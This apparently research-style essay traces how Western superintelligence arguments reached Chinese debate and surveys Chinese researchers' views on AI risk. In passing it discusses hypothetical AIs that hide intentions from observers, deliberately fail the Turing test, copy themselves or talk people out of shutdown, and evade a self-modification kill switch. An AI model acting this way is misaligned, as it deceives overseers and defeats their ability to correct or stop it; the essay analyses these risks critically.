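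Unlike Wang and Lee, Zhu also discusses machine values. In the Chinese text, he recalls a meeting where professors from several fields discussed whether robots might harm people. He told them that the ancient Chinese had already solved the problem. He reads the character 德 (virtue) as a picture of a crossroads, a heart and ten watching eyes, and takes it to mean that a moral choice is one other people would accept. He concludes that a robot should imagine how people would react to an action and take it only if they would approve. To do this, it has to learn what people value by watching them. Zhu's laboratory began by recording which chairs students preferred and calculating the forces on their bodies.

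This proposal addresses the machine's goals and is more serious than the argument about a flat battery, but it still runs into Bostrom's problem. A machine that can predict people's reactions can behave well, but it can also work out what to hide from them. Turry, for example, is excellent at predicting how its engineers will react. Zhu's rule about being watched would be safe only if the machine cared whether people would approve once they knew everything, and the rule doesn't explain how to make the machine care about what people can't see. It is unclear whether Zhu has since changed his mind.

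### What Lee thinks now

In 2018 Lee still wrote that general AI was decades away, according to TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee*. Two years later he told Project Syndicate that superintelligence was "not possible based on current technologies" and that there was no clear engineering route to general AI.

Kai-Fu Lee has clearly changed his mind about how fast AI is advancing. At a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026, he said that language models and agents had moved faster than he predicted, and that 40% of jobs lost to AI would be a very conservative estimate (Ganglani 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). In August he had said that AI would have the upper hand in every field that involves data, but that people would keep their value in intuition and relationships (Beijing Daily 2026, *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?*).

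Lee's view of the danger has changed less. In AiNews' *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, he worries more about people misusing general AI than about machines becoming self-aware. Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* contains a stronger warning, apparently also Lee's, that developers are moving too fast, without proper testing, and could set off a large-scale crisis. That is far from saying there is no engineering basis for concern, though it still doesn't predict extinction.

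### A historian who disagreed

In April 2015, two months before Wang's column, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily ran a long article on whether AI would be humanity's "terminator", *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗？* (Liu Liyuan, 2015). In it, Liu interviewed Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Jiang rejected the common argument that AI can never surpass people because an imitation can't outdo the original. He said that no theorem rules out a creation exceeding its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He agreed that the machines of the time were nowhere near surpassing people, but said that nobody can know when a breakthrough will come and that it might come soon. He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humanity was doing.

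The technical people in the article were calmer. Li Jie of the University of Cincinnati said that software doesn't think for itself and can improve only within the field its programmers choose. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student with a computing background, thought that in thirty-odd years AI might help ordinary people make decisions that weren't too terrible, such as which kind of savings account to open.

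Jiang relied heavily on films in his argument, and suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might develop feelings, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. But he also said that AIs planning a revolt would agree never to pass the Turing test, so that people wouldn't be on their guard. The test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Turry uses the same strategy, which neither Wang nor Lee discusses. Liu also repeats Kurzweil's figures about accelerating progress, which appear in Urban's essay too. Liu may have read the translation, or may have taken the figures from Kurzweil's book.

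Jiang, a historian, knew much less than Wang about how speech recognition worked, but he was more careful about the future than the engineers were, because he didn't treat the limits of 2015 as a forecast. At least one prominent Chinese AI researcher later went further than Jiang. In July 2026, Zeng Yi of Renmin University told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 华侨网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He said this was because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses.

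## Did the translation bring Bostrom's ideas into Chinese debate?

In 2015 William Wang told Chinese readers there was nothing to worry about, and by 2026 Zeng Yi was telling a forum in Beijing that AI could cause human extinction. No good evidence has turned up that Xie's translation started that change. A convincing case would need people who say they first met these ideas in the translation, later works that cite it, or words and examples that could only have come from it.

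### Looking for traces

The best evidence comes from the forum user who reread Xie's version after AlphaGo's victory and was frightened both times. That person clearly remembered the essay, but this doesn't show that they learned about superintelligence from it. A handful of web searches found no Chinese AI safety researcher who recalls reading the translation and no Chinese paper that cites Xie. This is weak evidence that none exist, because web searches cover WeChat and Chinese journal databases badly, and a scholar who became interested in AI risk through a blog post would probably cite Bostrom's book anyway.

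There is better evidence for the English original. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) judged that Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book, though he thought many details needed correcting. Wang's column describes how widely the Chinese version spread, but not what its readers came to believe.

Vocabulary is also weak evidence, because a Chinese author could have learned the terms narrow, general and super AI almost anywhere. A mention of Turry, the handwriting machine that exterminates humanity, or of the man from 1750 who might die of shock would be much stronger evidence, since another writer is unlikely to have invented either independently. Even these would point to Urban's essay but not necessarily to Xie's translation, because other people may have translated it too. The nearest candidate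 so far is Liu Liyuan's set of figures about accelerating progress, which may have come directly from Kurzweil.

### Other routes to the same ideas

Chinese readers could read Bostrom without going through Urban, because CITIC Press published *Superintelligence* in Chinese in 2015, the same year as Xie's translation. The book is much harder to read than the essay. According to Brundage, Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance", or roughly the effort put into improving the machine divided by how hard it is to improve. He also proposes that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. A Chinese author who uses these ideas more likely got them from the book than from Urban. But someone frightened by the essay on WeChat could then have bought the book.

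Huang Tiejun, a senior computer scientist at Peking University, also published an article in 2015 about a possible "superbrain", which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to copying the human brain, either physically or in software, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass it. He wrote that such machines could run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves. He hoped humanity would merge into the superbrain's evolution, but admitted that it was unclear "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". Much of this resembles Kurzweil's half of Urban's essay. Huang may have read the translation, but he studied the brain and computers and could have reached these ideas in many other ways.

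AlphaGo then gave the subject far more publicity than any essay could. It beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, eastern China, in May 2017. The matches made the first half of Urban's case, that machines might overtake people at something hard, much easier to believe, but they contained no argument about what a superintelligence would want.

Stephen Hawking made the argument in a video lecture to the GMIC technology conference in Beijing at the end of April 2017. The Chinese science site 知识分子 ("The Intellectual") published it in English and Chinese as *霍金最新演讲* (2017). Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. In the long term, he worried that people could lose control of superintelligences that don't act as humans wish. He mentioned the intelligence explosion by name, and said that existing ways of directing AI,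 such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), could not solve the control problem. He cited a computer's victory at Go as a sign of what was to come.

So by May 2017 a Chinese reader could get the core of Bostrom's worry from Stephen Hawking, without reading Xie's translation of Urban's essay. The Chinese version of Hawking's remarks is a little more alarming in one passage, where AI "would take off on its own" becomes AI breaking free of its restraints. Kai-Fu Lee sent in a question, but it was about how to restrain big internet companies that hold people's data. He remarked that restraining humans is harder than restraining AI.

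Films are another, older source of the fear. In *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations in interpretation"), Xu Yingjin blames science-fiction cinema for giving the public needless hope and panic about AI. Jiang Xiaoyuan, the historian who took the danger seriously in 2015, also drew his examples from films. Wang's frightened readers had probably all seen films about robots turning on their makers before they read about AI on WeChat.

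Policy interest in AI safety seems to have started later and with fewer people. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures then took part in international efforts such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and China eventually set up its own AI safety body, CnAISDA. Some of those scientists may well have read the essay in 2015, but the known steps toward policy involved researchers, conferences and joint statements. AI safety groups also organised lectures in China by foreign researchers and translated technical work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

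Some Chinese engineers now skip translations and read English sources directly. In Afra's *Topology of "China AI"*, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company describes deleting Zhihu soon after ChatGPT appeared, because it seemed to offer only recycled content. He moved to LessWrong, an English-language forum with a long history of discussing superintelligence. He remembers late 2022 and 2023 as an exciting time, before today's "AI doom anxiety". Afra thinks few people in Chinese technology believe superintelligence is coming. The engineer agrees, and names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as perhaps the only real believer in the industry. This is only one conversation, and some researchers outside the companies, such as Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, do take the idea seriously. Still, the engineer's account suggests that the translation did not lastingly persuade people in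 Chinese industry.

### Zhao Tingyang's superintelligence

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the most ambitious early Chinese treatment of the subject, a long essay on the risks of AI. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated it into English in 2018. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* lists Zhao's four near-term worries: the choices a self-driving car must make, unemployment, people becoming estranged from each other, and AI weapons. Zhao also treats superintelligence as an existential risk and sets out conditions for surviving it.

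Ding's title compares Zhao to Bostrom, but that isn't evidence that Zhao got his ideas from Bostrom, let alone from Xie's translation. Ding worked at Bostrom's institute, so Bostrom was the natural comparison. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay on. In this case the ideas went from Chinese into English.

Zhao and Bostrom agree that superintelligence could end humanity, but they differ on how to prevent that. Bostrom focuses mainly on the machine's final goal. Zhao's first condition is practically unlimited energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines have no reason to compete. This would help with a machine whose needs are finite, but not with Turry, whose goal has no upper limit and requires atoms as well as energy.

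Zhao's second condition is a kind of bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to change its own program. The idea is cleverer than it sounds, because Turry becomes dangerous by rewriting itself, and a working bomb would stop the intelligence explosion at the start. But a capable machine could leave its own program alone and write a better one from scratch. Developers would also have to choose to install the bomb, and companies that use AI to build better AI are unlikely to do so, because it would destroy any AI that tried to improve itself.

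The third condition is political and draws on Zhao's own philosophy. He proposes a worldwide order based on *tianxia* (天下), an old Chinese idea usually translated as "all under heaven". The reasoning, given by Yang Qingfeng (2025) in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, is that limits on AI will work only if the whole world cooperates, so the problem of AI is ultimately political. Bostrom also wants cooperation and holds that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, but Brundage complains that he says little about how to get competing projects to cooperate. Zhao at least sees that this is the hard part. However, a new world order is a very demanding safety measure, and there will be no time to build one first if AI moves as quickly as recent forecasts suggest.

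According to Yang, Zhao also thinks a superintelligence would bring an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级), by which he means an invention that opens up a new way of living and so defines a new possible world. This idea hardly matters to Bostrom's argument, which needs only a very capable machine with a bad goal.

### The three levels, ten years later

Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on the ethics of technology, published his paper in the November 2025 issue of 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*). He argues against the belief that AI rises smoothly from narrow to general to super, a progression much like Urban's staircase. He compares AI's actual development to a rock that has cracked but not quite split.

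Yang identifies three breaks. In the technical break, AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. In the philosophical break, superintelligent systems start to know things for themselves, including things no human body could have taught them. The third break concerns existence, and Yang prefers to call it a "leap" because he finds Zhao's word "upgrade" too mild, since it still suggests continuity.

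One of Yang's examples is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots. It can work out which nearby object would serve as a makeshift hammer, and Yang takes this as a sign that machines with bodies are beginning to act as subjects. This seems like weak evidence. Choosing a rock to hit things with shows useful general knowledge, but a system could have that knowledge and still be a tool in every sense that matters to its owner.

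Yang is more convincing on what happens when people try to switch a machine off. People can discard a broken hammer without explaining why, but a superintelligence might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of it. This is close to Bostrom's point about self-preservation. Yang then borrows the "leap of faith" that Kierkegaard found in the story of Abraham, and suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally. Bostrom would find this alarming, because he argues that people should get a superintelligence's goals right beforehand, and that trusting it afterwards won't help if they haven't.

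The paper is good evidence that Chinese philosophers still argue about the three levels, but it gives little indication of where the levels came from. Yang discusses another author's division of AI into six types, as well as Google DeepMind's scale, which runs from objects with no AI to AI "masters". The web edition leaves out the notes, so only the printed journal could show whether Urban or Xie is among the references. Yang also writes that very few scholars treat superintelligence as a political problem, and mentions only Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian-based AI pioneer, and apparently Bostrom. Yang would be unlikely to write this if Urban's version of Bostrom had come to dominate Chinese thought a decade earlier.

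### What Chinese scientists say now

Several of China's most senior AI scientists now talk openly about losing control of machines. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as clever as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers can't reliably steer neural networks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has some incentive to stress the problem.

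Zhang's worry about superintelligence differs somewhat from Bostrom's. He warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and a 2021 paper on the risks of general AI by Huang Tiejun and six colleagues also lists consciousness that people can't control as a source of danger. In Bostrom's account, an unconscious machine could be just as deadly. Zhang may be using "consciousness" loosely, to mean something like having long-term plans of its own, in which case his view is close to Bostrom's. But if these statements are meant literally, they suggest that the fear of superintelligence has spread further in China than Bostrom's reasons for it.

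Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a 45-degree line. He introduced this idea soon after METR, an American evaluation group, published a similar graph. The distinctive graph and the close dates suggest that he may have borrowed the idea, though they don't prove it. This is stronger evidence of influence than any linking a Chinese scientist to Xie's translation.

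Huang Tiejun has publicly discussed these questions for longer than most. He now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

On 12 June 2026 Huang appeared on stage with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Someone asked how people could control the risks of AI and ensure that it benefits humanity. In Jia Jiye's *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (2026), a report for China Youth Daily, Huang answers that words like "control" and "ensure" are unrealistic. He compares humanity and AI to parents and children, who have conflicts but can't be separated. Wang Jian was more relaxed, and observed that dogs have a far better sense of smell than people and nobody feels threatened.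 But a better sense of smell gives dogs little power over people, while an AI that was far better than people at persuasion and hacking could have a great deal.

The next day Huang, who heads one of China's leading AI institutes, answered reporters' questions for more than seventy minutes. 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) summarizes his view of self-improving AI as "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), which is roughly the premise of the second half of Urban's essay. Huang nevertheless advises against exaggerating the danger. He says that AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two may be able to coexist rationally.

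That reassurance overlooks the competition for land. Power stations and farms both need it, and a machine that generated enough electricity could leave very little for wheat. Turry has no interest in human food, yet she covers the planet with solar panels. In the same interview, Huang says that people can monitor a robot's intentions and correct it at every step. Perhaps he is describing the robots of the next few years there, and a more distant kind of AI when he calls control unrealistic. If so, what happens between those two stages is the important question.

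### "AI 2027" in Chinese

The American scenario "AI 2027" shows how an English-language forecast reached China ten years after Urban's. "AI 2027" came out in early April 2025. Within a day, the WeChat account AI Era published an article about it, with a headline about a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of video games. The headline was similar in tone to the one used on WeChat for Urban's essay in 2015. The Chinese news sites Sina Finance and The Paper carried the story too.

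AI Era's article kept the technical milestones but left out everything about China. In the original, China and the United States race towards superintelligence, and Chinese spies steal an American model. It isn't clear whether the writer, an editor or an official made that choice. The omission changes the argument, because readers still learn that machines may take over, but not that the race is the main reason the people in the scenario take such risks with safety.

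Several Chinese accounts also describe "AI 2027" as a 76-page document, although it has 71 pages, so their writers evidently copied from one another or from the same source. A mistake shared by Xie's translation and later Chinese writing could connect the two in the same way, if anyone found one.

Readers on Zhihu got closer to the original. A question about the scenario drew more than 155,000 views and at least 36 answers in its first few days. One user took the forecast more seriously because of Daniel Kokotajlo's record of accurate predictions, but was still critical of it. Others called it semi-science fiction, and many objected to its portrayal of China. Several users questioned the scenario's assumptions about the difficulty of alignment, which is a more useful discussion than whether humans could only wait to die.

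Almost none of them could have relied on a full translation. The only complete Chinese version known from those first weeks was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model and had 105 views.
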